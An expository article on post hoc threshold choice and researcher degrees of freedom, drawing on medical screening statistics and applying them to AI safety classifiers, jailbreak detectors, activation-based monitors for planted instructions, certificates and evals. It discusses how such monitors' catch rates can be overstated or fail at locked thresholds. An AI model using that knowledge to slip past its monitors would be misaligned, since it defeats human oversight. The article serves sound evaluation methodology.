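# Post hoc threshold choice and researcher degrees of freedom in AI safety claims

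## Scores, thresholds and the choices an evaluator can make

Post hoc threshold choice means picking a cutoff, a comparison level or a pass mark after seeing the results that the pick affects. It is one case of what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices open to an analyst, each of which can change the result. Researchers in medicine and psychology have worked on this problem for decades, and it now arises in AI safety too. Developers run classifiers that flag harmful requests, publish certificates (mathematical or statistical guarantees about how a system behaves under stated conditions), and use structured tests called evals to check models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. In each case, somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a measurement into a verdict, and if they choose it after seeing the results, the reported performance can exceed what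 new data would show.

### One classifier, four headlines

A hypothetical classifier reads the prompts people send to a chatbot and scores each one from 0 to 1, with higher scores for prompts that look more harmful. The scores don't block any prompts by themselves, so someone has to pick a threshold above which the classifier flags a prompt. The developer runs the classifier on 1,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones and counts the flags at four thresholds.

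| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | TPR | Harmless prompts flagged | FPR | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 420 | 42% | 10 | 0.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.7 | 680 | 68% | 100 | 1% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 880 | 88% | 500 | 5% | 94.4% |
| 0.3 | 970 | 97% | 2,000 | 20% | 81.5% |

The true-positive rate (TPR), which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags, or one minus what doctors call specificity. Each row gives one operating point, which is the classifier's TPR and FPR at one threshold.

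A press release could use a different headline from each row. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier "catches 97% of harmful prompts". At 0.9, it raises "one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts". At 0.7, it is "96% accurate", though a classifier that flagged nothing would be 91% accurate on this mix of prompts. At 0.5, it has "the best balance", because TPR minus FPR is largest there. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, describe this last rule, the Youden index, as by far the most common way to pick a cutoff in studies of depression screening.

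All four cases use the same model and data. According to a course page from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, a model's fitted parameters and outputs are set before anyone picks a threshold, so a single accuracy figure hides that choice. A reader who sees two of the headlines in different places may well combine them and imagine a classifier that catches 97% of attacks with one false alarm per thousand, but no row of the table comes close to that.

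To compare two systems, an evaluator must also choose an iso-level, the common value at which one quantity is fixed so that the systems can be compared on another. Suppose a rival classifier catches 60% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%, and 93% at an FPR of 5%. The first classifier catches more at 1% (68% against 60%), but the rival catches more at 5% (93% against 88%). Rozenshteyn, in a post on the forum LessWrong, asked anyone presenting a classifier for misaligned behaviour to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. If everybody used those levels, nobody could choose a different one because it favoured their system.

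Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls. The area equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. Joining the table's four points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.96. But more than four fifths of that area lies at FPRs above 20%, where hardly anyone would run a filter.

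A detector with a high AUROC can have very different TPRs at nearby thresholds. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals. One detector, MTK on Llama-2, had an AUROC of 0.94 on one family of jailbreaks. It caught 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. An evaluator who moved the threshold slightly after seeing the curve could have reported almost any TPR, although the jump is probably steeper than usual because the prompts in that family share one underlying request.

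Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in a monitor that reads an AI agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has planted. One version reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 attacks at the threshold Gao had locked for a 5% false-alarm budget. Part of this gap arises because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the alarm rate over cases of up to ten attempts each, and the unit of analysis is another choice an evaluator makes.

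How, then, does one set a threshold without looking at the results? The usual way is to keep two sets of data apart. The calibration set serves only to set the threshold, and the test set only to measure performance at it. Tehabsim and colleagues write the rule as

τ_α = Q_{1−α}({ s(x) : x ∈ C })

where C is a calibration set of harmless prompts, s(x) is the score of prompt x, α is the FPR the developer is willing to accept, and Q is the quantile. With 200 harmless prompts and a target of 5%, the developer sorts the 200 scores and puts the threshold where ten of them lie above it. The developer then runs the classifier on prompts that played no part in this and counts the false alarms. That count gives the realised FPR, which may differ from the target.

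The developer in the invented example did not split the prompts this way. If they pick 0.7 because its row looks good, all 11,000 prompts become calibration data and none are left for testing.

A threshold is prespecified if someone chose it before seeing the results it affects, and post hoc if they chose it afterwards. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a checklist for dental researchers, name earlier studies, clinical practice and the manufacturer's recommendation among the acceptable grounds for a prespecified threshold. According to the checklist, an exploratory threshold, chosen to maximise performance, risks overstating a test's accuracy.

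### Thresholds in certificates and evals

In a statistical certificate, the error level serves as the threshold. Gao's certificate limits false alarms to at most 5% of new harmless cases from the same source, with 95% confidence. The simplest way to get such a certificate is to take m harmless calibration cases and set the alarm threshold at the highest score among them. This fails only if none of the m cases falls in the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. Getting that probability below 5% takes at least 59 cases.

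The evaluator chooses both fives in this calculation. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 harmless cases. A 10% false-alarm level requires 29 cases at 95% confidence, so Gao's rule set no threshold and the monitor abstained. At 90% confidence, it requires only 22. An analyst who lowered the confidence level after counting the cases could have published a certificate.

A robustness certificate proves that a system's verdict on an input stays the same if the input changes by no more than a set amount, called the radius. A developer can report the share of test inputs certified at a small radius or at a large one, and the share at the small radius is always at least as high.

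Evaluators set thresholds at several stages of an eval. A judge cutoff turns a graded score for one response into a yes or no. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), a scorer called SEAV grades responses against a rubric, and those that meet a cutoff of 0.25 count as successful jailbreaks. The 0.25 cutoff is not a natural boundary, and the paper tests cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.95 to check whether the choice drives the results. On one of its datasets, SEAV beat the strongest competing method at every cutoff tested, so the choice hardly matters for that comparison.

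A pass mark then turns the total into a verdict on the whole system. Gao required each monitor to catch at least 80% of the cases it was meant to catch, at both a 5% and a 10% false-alarm budget, and froze that requirement before analysing any operating point. A monitor for high-stakes inputs caught 64% and 74%, respectively, and one that predicted whether a model would refuse a request caught 72% and 78%. Both failed, but the second would have passed at a 70% mark, and both would have passed at 60%. Gao does not defend 80% as the right number for every use. The threshold is valuable because Gao set it in advance.

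The capability threshold sits above these. It is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Policies may describe such levels in words, for instance as giving a novice real help with a weapon. Someone then has to decide which eval score matches that description, so the effective threshold can change without any change to the policy's wording.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

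An evaluator also chooses the model version, the prompts, which responses to exclude and when to stop collecting data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named choices like these researcher degrees of freedom and measured how much they can affect results. One of their examples involves thresholds. In about 30 psychology articles on reaction times, they found that researchers used different rules to exclude responses that were too fast to be genuine. Some dropped the fastest 2.5%, while others dropped everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, or everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so any of them is easy to justify afterwards.

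Simmons and colleagues measured the effect by simulating experiments with no real difference between groups. They drew random data for two groups of 20 and tested for a difference at the usual level of p < .05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so a single test planned in advance should give a false positive 5% of the time. They then gave the simulated researcher some freedom in the analysis and counted how often at least one analysis was significant across 15,000 samples.

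| Freedom allowed | False-positive rate at p < .05 |
| --- | --- |
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with the option to drop one | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each freedom looks tolerable on its own. If the four were independent, these rates would combine to a false-positive rate of roughly 35%. The simulated rate is far higher because the choices can be combined. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three treatments of gender and four ways of using the conditions allow up to 72 analyses of one study. Even with a stricter threshold of p < .01, the combined rate was still 21.5%.

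Simmons and colleagues also exploited this flexibility in an experiment with real data. They played undergraduates either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, and reported that listening to the Beatles song made people almost a year and a half younger (p = .040). Their first write-up left out a third song, many other measures, and that they had checked the results after about every ten participants. It also reported only the analysis that adjusted for the age of each participant's father, without which the p-value was .33.

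AI evals make this kind of search much faster and cheaper. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that two things have limited it elsewhere. Human participants cost money, and standard machine-learning benchmarks come with fixed test sets and metrics. Neither limit applies to experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, because running another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and the prompts, settings and scoring rules are all open. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number shown beforehand. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of that spread must reflect real differences, because the versions used different models and questions. The spread therefore shows how much room an evaluator has to choose, but it doesn't measure a false-positive rate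 the way the psychology simulations do.

### Forking paths

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that researcher degrees of freedom can bias results even when researchers act in good faith and don't search for a favorable analysis. They came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking", because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

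Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. An analyst may (1) run the only test there is; (2) pick one test from many before seeing the data; (3) look at the data, find that one analysis seems the sensible one, and run just that; or (4) run many analyses and report the best. Nearly everybody agrees that the fourth is cheating. Gelman and Loken claim that researchers commonly do the third, believe they are doing the second, and hear criticism as an accusation of doing the fourth.

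The third procedure is a problem because a p-value depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and computing it assumes the analyst would have run the same test on any other sample. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better at a maths problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. If the pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could say that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher would compute a single p-value either way, but many different data sets would have counted as a success. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, makes the same point in terms of replications. An analyst who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample would not transform it in a sample where it wasn't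 skewed, and the analysis not run counts as an additional test.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores can bias the reported FPR even if the evaluator tries only one threshold. An evaluator might plot the scores for the harmless examples, see that they thin out above 0.62, set the threshold there, and compute one TPR and one FPR. If the scores in another sample had thinned out at 0.58 or 0.66, the evaluator would have set the threshold there instead. The reported FPR will tend to be too low, because the threshold sits just past the point where this sample's harmless scores ended.

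Gelman and Loken accept that it is odd to criticise a study for what the researchers would have done with other data, but reply that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted this kind of reasoning. A more serious limit of their argument is that it shows a bias is possible without showing how large it is. They grant that the problem is smaller when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. It can be severe when those conditions fail. The published version, American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), recounts how the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a strong link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with the protocol and analysis fixed in advance. Based on the first estimate, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but the result was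 p = .59.

### Optimism, transfer gap and selective reporting

A reported figure can be too good for at least three reasons, and the cure for one may do nothing for another.

Optimism is how much better a threshold performs on the data used to choose it than on new data from the same source. It shrinks as the sample grows. Levis and colleagues drew mock studies from 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire, and picked the best-looking cutoff in each. On average, this overestimated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and by 1.8 points with 1,000. When the cutoff was fixed beforehand, the average error was under one point at every sample size.

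The transfer gap is the change in performance when a fixed threshold is applied to data from a different source, and more data from the old source will not close it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. MTK's FPR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it ran on. With 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rise to about 9%. Calibrating on the same number of prompts from real users gave a lower FPR, so the source of the prompts caused the rise. Prespecifying a threshold removes optimism but does not reduce the transfer gap, which appeared here even though the thresholds were chosen without looking at the test data.

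Selective reporting means showing only some of the thresholds, metrics, benchmarks or runs one tried, and how much it misleads depends on how many were tried. Suppose a classifier's true rate of catching attacks is 80% and each eval uses a fresh sample of 200 attacks. The better of two runs will overstate the TPR by 1.6 points on average, the best of ten by 4.4, and the best of twenty by 5.3. If the developer publishes all ten runs, readers can average them to remove this bias. Selective reporting can also mislead when every figure is exact, as with the four headlines above.

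In medicine, researchers can sometimes recover the results that published studies left out. An abstract from Brooke Levis's group in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection from a 2016 symposium, compared published results with the full data behind 13 studies of the same depression questionnaire. Eleven of the 13 had published results for the standard cutoff of 10, but only three to six had done so for any other given cutoff. Pooling the published figures gave about the right sensitivity at 10 but was off by 5–15% at every other cutoff, because researchers tended to report results for cutoffs close to the one that had worked best in their own sample.

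## Calculations and simulations where the true accuracy is known

Measuring optimism requires both the true accuracy and the reported accuracy, but most real evaluations provide only the reported one. Statisticians can instead calculate the error from assumptions about how scores are distributed, or simulate thousands of small studies from a population whose true accuracy they know. For a classifier that works fairly well, both methods show that picking the best threshold on a few hundred cases inflates the reported accuracy by about a few percentage points. The error is much larger when the classifier is weak, when one class has only a handful of cases, or when the target false positive rate is very low.

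### Why the best threshold looks better than it is

Let J(t) be the true value of TPR minus FPR at threshold t, and Ĵ(t) its value in one sample. If someone fixes t beforehand, Ĵ(t) is right on average, because the samples in which it is too high balance those in which it is too low. Now suppose the evaluator looks at the whole curve and picks the threshold t̂ where Ĵ is highest. In every sample, Ĵ(t̂) is at least as high as Ĵ(t*), where t* is the truly best threshold. Averaging over samples gives

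E[Ĵ(t̂)] ≥ E[Ĵ(t*)] = J(t*) ≥ E[J(t̂)]

E[Ĵ(t̂)] is the average figure the evaluator reports, and E[J(t̂)] is the average performance on new data. E[Ĵ(t̂)] is at least J(t*) because the expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations. J(t*) is at least E[J(t̂)] because no threshold can truly beat the best one. Optimism therefore has two parts: on average, the reported figure is higher than the classifier's best true performance, and the chosen threshold performs worse than the best one. Most of the simulations below compare reported accuracy with J(t*), so they capture only the first part and somewhat understate the total.

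The inequality holds whatever the shape of the score distributions, and it would also hold for an evaluator who maximised plain accuracy. But it gives only the direction of the error.

### A ceiling on the error

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality supplies an upper limit. Let F(t) be the true share of a class that scores at or below t, and F̂(t) the share in a sample of n independent cases. Then

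P( max over t of |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

TPR is one minus F for harmful cases, and FPR is one minus F for harmless ones, so the inequality limits the error in either rate. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n. The table compares ε with the usual 95% margin for a single threshold fixed in advance. That margin is calculated at a rate of 50%, where it is widest.

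| Cases in the class | Largest error at any threshold | Error at one fixed threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.6 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.0 point |

The DKW limit covers every threshold at once, so it still holds for a threshold someone picked after seeing the data. Allowing that choice widens the margin of error by less than 40%, even though a sample of 1,000 offers up to 1,000 different thresholds. The increase is small because neighbouring thresholds classify nearly all cases the same way, so their errors rise and fall together.

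For the hypothetical classifier in the previous section, with 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, every TPR should be within 4.3 points of the truth and every FPR within 1.4. Covering both classes at once takes slightly wider limits, 4.7 and 1.5. The FPR limit is reassuring for the row with an FPR of 20% but useless for the row with an FPR of 0.1%, where a 1.4-point error would make the true rate fifteen times the reported one.

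### How large the error usually is

The DKW limit concerns the worst threshold on the curve, in all but 5% of samples. An evaluator cares more about the average error at the threshold they picked, which is a good deal smaller. Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, explain why. Suppose J has one smooth peak, at t*, and the evaluator misses it by a distance d. Near the top of a smooth peak, the true loss grows as d². The sample can mislead the evaluator about which of the two thresholds is better only through the cases that score between them, since both thresholds treat all other cases alike. The number of such cases is proportional to d, so the noise in the comparison is about √(d/n). The evaluator goes wrong only as far as the noise can outweigh the loss:

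d² ≈ √(d/n), so d ≈ n^(−1/3) and d² ≈ n^(−2/3)

Mohammadi and van de Geer prove these rates for the threshold and for its excess error. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, proves that optimism shrinks at the n^(−2/3) rate, both for the overall error and for the error in each class. Ten times the data reduces optimism by a factor of 4.6, the DKW limit by a factor of 3.2, and the scatter in the chosen threshold by a factor of only about 2.2. An evaluator can therefore know a classifier's accuracy quite well and still be unsure where its best threshold lies.

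Huang's simulations fit the theory. In one setting, Huang fitted a classifier with three informative features and a threshold, and measured its error on the same data. The measured error rate was 3.8 points too low with 100 cases in each class. With 500, it was 1.4 points too low, close to the 1.3 that the n^(−2/3) rule predicts. Adding three uninformative features increased the underestimate at 100 cases per class from 3.8 points to 5.9. An evaluator who tunes more settings on the test data will therefore underestimate the error by more, even when the extra settings are useless.

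The theory also gives the size of the error for a single threshold. If harmless and harmful scores follow normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, the best threshold has a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%. With m cases in each class, the reported TPR minus FPR exceeds the best true value by about 0.78 × m^(−2/3) on average, and the true value at the chosen threshold falls short of that best by about a third as much. These two gaps are 3.6 and 1.2 percentage points when m is 100, and 0.8 and 0.3 points when m is 1,000.

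The rate at which the error falls depends on the shape of the peak. Mohammadi and van de Geer give the general form n^(−(1+ε)/(1+2ε)), where ε is 1 for a smooth peak, 0 where the probability of a harmful label jumps at the threshold, and larger for flatter peaks. The error falls as 1/n at a jump, and the rate slows towards 1/√n as the peak flattens.

Choosing a threshold post hoc inflates the measured performance of a worthless detector more than that of a good one. If a classifier's scores are pure noise, its true J (TPR minus FPR) is zero at every threshold. With no peak to keep the search in one region, the evaluator can pick whichever threshold does best by chance. The highest measured J will average 8.4 percentage points on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and 2.8 points on 1,000 of each.

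### Simulated and resampled studies

The standard demonstration in medicine is *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008). Its basic set-up matches the normal case above. Test results average 100 in healthy people and 120 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 10, so the best cutoff is 110 and the true sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. Leeflang and colleagues simulated 2,000 studies at each sample size and used the Youden index to choose each study's cutoff from its own data. With 40 people per study, half of them sick, the typical estimate of both sensitivity and specificity was 90%. With 200 people, it was 86%. For these two sample sizes, the n^(−2/3) formula gives 89% and 86%, and the DKW limits, with 20 and 100 people per class, are 30 and 13.6 points.

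Those are medians, and individual studies varied widely. Leeflang (2008), in *Systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that a quarter of the 40-person studies put sensitivity at 80% or lower, below the true value. A post hoc threshold makes a flattering result more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Even among the simulated 200-person studies, 27% overstated accuracy by more than five points.

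The thesis also compares published studies from five systematic reviews of medical tests. Each review included both studies that fixed a cutoff beforehand and studies that picked one from their data. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity, was 1.71 times as high in the studies with data-driven cutoffs (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.82). With that increase, a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 84% would appear to have 87.4% for each. This is close to the bias found in the simulations, but the confidence interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference, and studies that pick cutoffs from their data may also be weaker in other ways.

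Levis and colleagues used data from real people instead of invented distributions. They pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, of whom 4,541 had major depression. In this pool, the cutoff with the highest Youden index was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. This cutoff differs from the standard one of 10 partly because the pool mixed studies that used different diagnostic interviews. The researchers then drew 1,000 mock studies from this pool at each of four sizes. Some of them had earlier done the same with 13,255 people who had filled in the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, compared with the pool's true value at its best cutoff.

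| Participants per study | PHQ-9 sensitivity | PHQ-9 specificity | PHQ-9 sensitivity, cutoff fixed at 8 | Edinburgh sensitivity | Edinburgh specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +6.5 | −1.3 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +1.4 | −1.0 |

The fixed-cutoff column is the control, with samples just as small and just as noisy.

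Adding the PHQ-9 errors in sensitivity and specificity gives errors in the Youden index of 7.0, 4.6, 2.2 and 1.2 points. Starting from 7.0, the n^(−2/3) rule predicts 4.4, 2.4 and 1.5, which is close for a rule that ignores the questionnaire's whole-number scores. The Edinburgh errors fall faster than the rule predicts, from 5.2 to 0.4. Because the cutoffs are whole numbers, searching for one adds little error once samples are large enough to find the right one. In the 1,000-person studies, 71% found it for the Edinburgh scale, compared with 33% for the PHQ-9.

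Nearly all the error is in sensitivity, because only about one participant in ten was depressed. A mock study of 100 people contained around ten cases, so moving one of them across the cutoff changed its sensitivity by about ten points. Choosing the best cutoff exploits noise mainly in the smaller class, where there is more of it. Leeflang found the same pattern in the simulations. The bias was 5.9 points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity when 10% of people were sick, and 2.2 and 6.7 when 90% were sick.

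In PHQ-9 samples of 100 people, the "optimal" cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 on a 27-point scale, and it was 8 in only 17% of them. In samples of 1,000, it still ranged from 5 to 11. All the samples came from one pool, so these differences were due to chance. Most published studies are near the small end of this range. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases, which by the table implies an overstatement of about five points. In 76% of those studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of these, the researchers recommended their own cutoff for their population. Levis and colleagues suspect that many such recommendations fit noise.

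Cross-validation is the obvious correction. The evaluator splits the data into, for example, ten parts, picks a threshold on nine, measures performance on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Huang finds that this removes most of the optimism in the overall error but estimates the error in each class poorly. In larger samples, its per-class estimates are further from the truth than the uncorrected ones. Each round picks a slightly different threshold. Near the best threshold, a small shift hardly changes the overall error, because the errors it adds in one class are offset by those it removes in the other, but it does change TPR and FPR separately. The evaluator is therefore averaging the TPRs of ten thresholds, none of which is the one they will use.

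Huang's correction estimates the optimism in subsamples and scales it down to the full sample using the n^(−2/3) rule. In a data set of 64 breast cancer patients and 52 healthy volunteers, a four-feature classifier appeared to miss 3.1% of cancers. The corrected estimate was 8.5%, with an upper 95% limit of 16.1%.

### Cutoffs that never reach print

Each of the mock studies above reported one cutoff, and a reader could see which one. A reviewer who pools published studies faces the selective reporting described in the previous section, which made pooled sensitivity for the PHQ-9 wrong at every cutoff except the standard one. But pooled specificity was within 2% at every cutoff, according to the abstract from Brooke Levis's group in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*.

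Levis and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that pooled sensitivity is too low below the standard cutoff and too high above it. In samples where the questionnaire missed many depressed people, the best cutoff was low, and the researchers published results for cutoffs around it. Published results for low cutoffs therefore came mainly from samples where the questionnaire had performed badly.

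In one case this produced an impossible result. Raising a cutoff can only reduce the number of people who exceed it or leave it unchanged, so sensitivity cannot rise. The review protocol *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)* points out that in a 2012 meta-analysis of the PHQ-9, sensitivity improved as the cutoff rose. Each published figure may have been correct for its own sample, but the curve was wrong because each point came from a different set of studies. A survey that pooled jailbreak detectors' TPRs at whatever FPR each paper chose would have the same flaw, and the flaw might be harder to notice.

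Readers can seldom tell from a paper how its cutoff was chosen. *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* reports that 70% of 106 recent studies did not adequately explain their choice of cutoff. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, writes that reviewers assessing risk of bias often take the mere presence of a threshold as proof that it was prespecified.

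### False positives from "optimal" cutpoints

Searching for the best threshold may shift sensitivity by only a few points, but it does far more damage when the question is whether a measurement predicts anything at all. Cancer researchers often split patients into two groups by the level of a tumour marker and test whether one group survives longer. Many of them tried every possible split and reported the one with the smallest p-value. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) explained the problem in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Altman (1998) gave the main figures in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, a letter complaining that the practice had continued. The false-positive rate is around 40% where it should be 5%, and a smallest p-value of 0.002 corresponds to about 0.05 once the search is accounted for.

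Forty per cent is roughly what an analyst would get from ten independent tests of a worthless marker. Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, checked the figure on real data. They took 109 breast cancer patients and shuffled one measurement, the share of tumour cells copying their DNA, at random among them, so that it could not predict anything. In 100 shuffles, the best cutpoint was significant 44 times. They then applied a correction for the search:

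p_corrected = φ(z)(z − 1/z) ln((1−ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z

Here z is the normal score that matches the smallest p-value, φ is the normal density, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range whom the search leaves out. With ε at 10%, a smallest p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.045, which agrees with Altman's figure. After the correction, 5 of the 100 shuffles were significant, the number expected by chance. In the unshuffled data, the best cutpoint had a p-value of 0.007 before the correction and 0.123 after it. Patients above that cutpoint had 2.4 times the risk of relapse or death.

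Holländer and colleagues also simulated markers with real effects, and the results support the point about flat peaks. With no true effect, the usual 95% confidence interval for the effect at the best cutpoint contained the true value only 59.5% of the time. When patients above the true cutpoint had about twice the risk, the interval contained the true value 98% of the time, because a strong effect leads the search to a cutpoint near the true one.

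Corrections of this kind have existed since the early 1980s, and researchers still need them. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* searched for the best cutpoint of a gene's activity in three groups of brain cancer patients. In one group, the search gave a hazard ratio of 1.8, meaning patients with high activity died at nearly twice the rate of the others. The p-value was 0.004 before correction and 0.094 after. In another group, the best cutpoint made high activity look protective.

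Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross validation*, found that holding out data through cross-validation also gave an unbiased estimate of a marker's effect, but with about 10% less power than the threshold search when the true effect was large. The simplest remedy is to split at the median or another percentile fixed in advance, which introduces no bias, according to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*.

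### The best of K configurations

People evaluating AI systems can search over much more than the threshold. A team may try 20 monitor prompts, or several models and layers to read activations from, and report the highest-scoring one. Picking the best of K configurations has the same effect as picking the best of K runs of a single classifier if the configurations are all equally good and each is tested on its own sample, so that their errors are independent and roughly normal. The table extends the previous section's figures for repeated runs and adds the excess over the true accuracy in standard errors.

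| Configurations tried (K) | Average excess, in standard errors | Excess in TPR with 200 attacks (true TPR 80%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 1.9 | 5.3 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 6.4 points |

The excess over the true accuracy grows very slowly with the number of configurations K, never faster than √(2 ln K), so most of it appears while K is still small. Going from 20 configurations to 50 adds barely a percentage point.

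Two things shrink these figures in practice. First, if all the configurations run on the same attacks, a sample that happens to be easy raises all their scores together and gives none an advantage. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Second, if one configuration really is better than the rest by several standard errors, it will usually be chosen because it is better, and little optimism remains.

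In Leeflang's 40-person simulations, choosing the best threshold on the whole curve made sensitivity and specificity each about six points too high, and so the Youden index about 12 points too high. The index's standard error at a fixed threshold is 11.6 points, so the search inflated it by about one standard error, as much as reporting the best of four independent configurations would. In the 200-person simulations, the search inflated it about as much as reporting the best of three. For a detector that works, trying 20 prompts on separate samples and reporting the best can inflate the result about twice as much as searching for a threshold. A paper that describes its threshold rule carefully but omits how many prompts its team tried may therefore address only the smaller source of inflation.

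### Thresholds for very low false-positive rates

Depression researchers give sensitivity and specificity equal weight. A company that screens millions of harmless messages a day would get too many false positives that way, so it usually wants a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% or less. The threshold for that rate is in the far tail of the harmless scores, where even a decent sample has few cases.

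Suppose a developer aims at an FPR of 1%, scores 100 harmless prompts, and sets the threshold at the highest score. A new harmless prompt is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it lands above all the others with a probability of 1/101, or just under 1%. On average, then, the developer hits the target. But that average runs over all the sets of 100 prompts the developer might have drawn. For any one set, the calculation behind Gao's 59-case minimum gives the probability that the true FPR exceeds x:

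(1 − x)^100

This equals 0.05 when x is 2.95%. So one in twenty developers who follow the procedure exactly will get a true FPR above 2.95%, and another one in twenty will get one below about 0.05%. If they measure the FPR on the same 100 prompts, all of them will report zero.

The error in the FPR also affects the TPR. Suppose harmful scores follow the same normal distribution as harmless ones, but shifted three standard deviations higher. At an FPR of 1%, the classifier catches 75% of attacks. At an FPR of 2.95% it catches 87%, and at 0.05% it catches 39%. Two teams could test the same classifier honestly, each with 100 calibration prompts, and publish TPRs nearly 50 points apart.

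More data helps, but the number of harmless scores above the threshold matters much more than the total. With the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the FPR exceeds about 1.6% one time in twenty. With the threshold at the hundredth-highest of 10,000, it exceeds about 1.2% equally often. Aiming for 0.1% with 1,000 prompts again means relying on a single score, and the true rate can again be three times the target. The DKW limit doesn't help here, because even with 10,000 prompts it allows an error of 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target.

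### Test sets for AI classifiers

AI safety evaluations often have plenty of harmless data but few attacks, much like a depression study with few depressed people. Gao tested a monitor for planted instructions on 38 attacks. With 38 cases, the DKW limit on the error in the TPR is 22 points. If the true TPR is 80%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the best of 20 equally good versions, each tested on a separate set of 38 attacks, would appear to catch about 92%. Adding harmless prompts would make the FPR estimate more precise but would not change these figures.

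Attacks also tend to come in families, because red-teamers reword one request many times. A detector that catches one version will often catch the rest, but all the formulas above assume independent cases, so they understate the uncertainty. If 200 attacks consist of 20 rewordings of each of ten requests, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 19 independent attacks. The standard error of an 80% TPR then rises from 2.8 points to 9.2.

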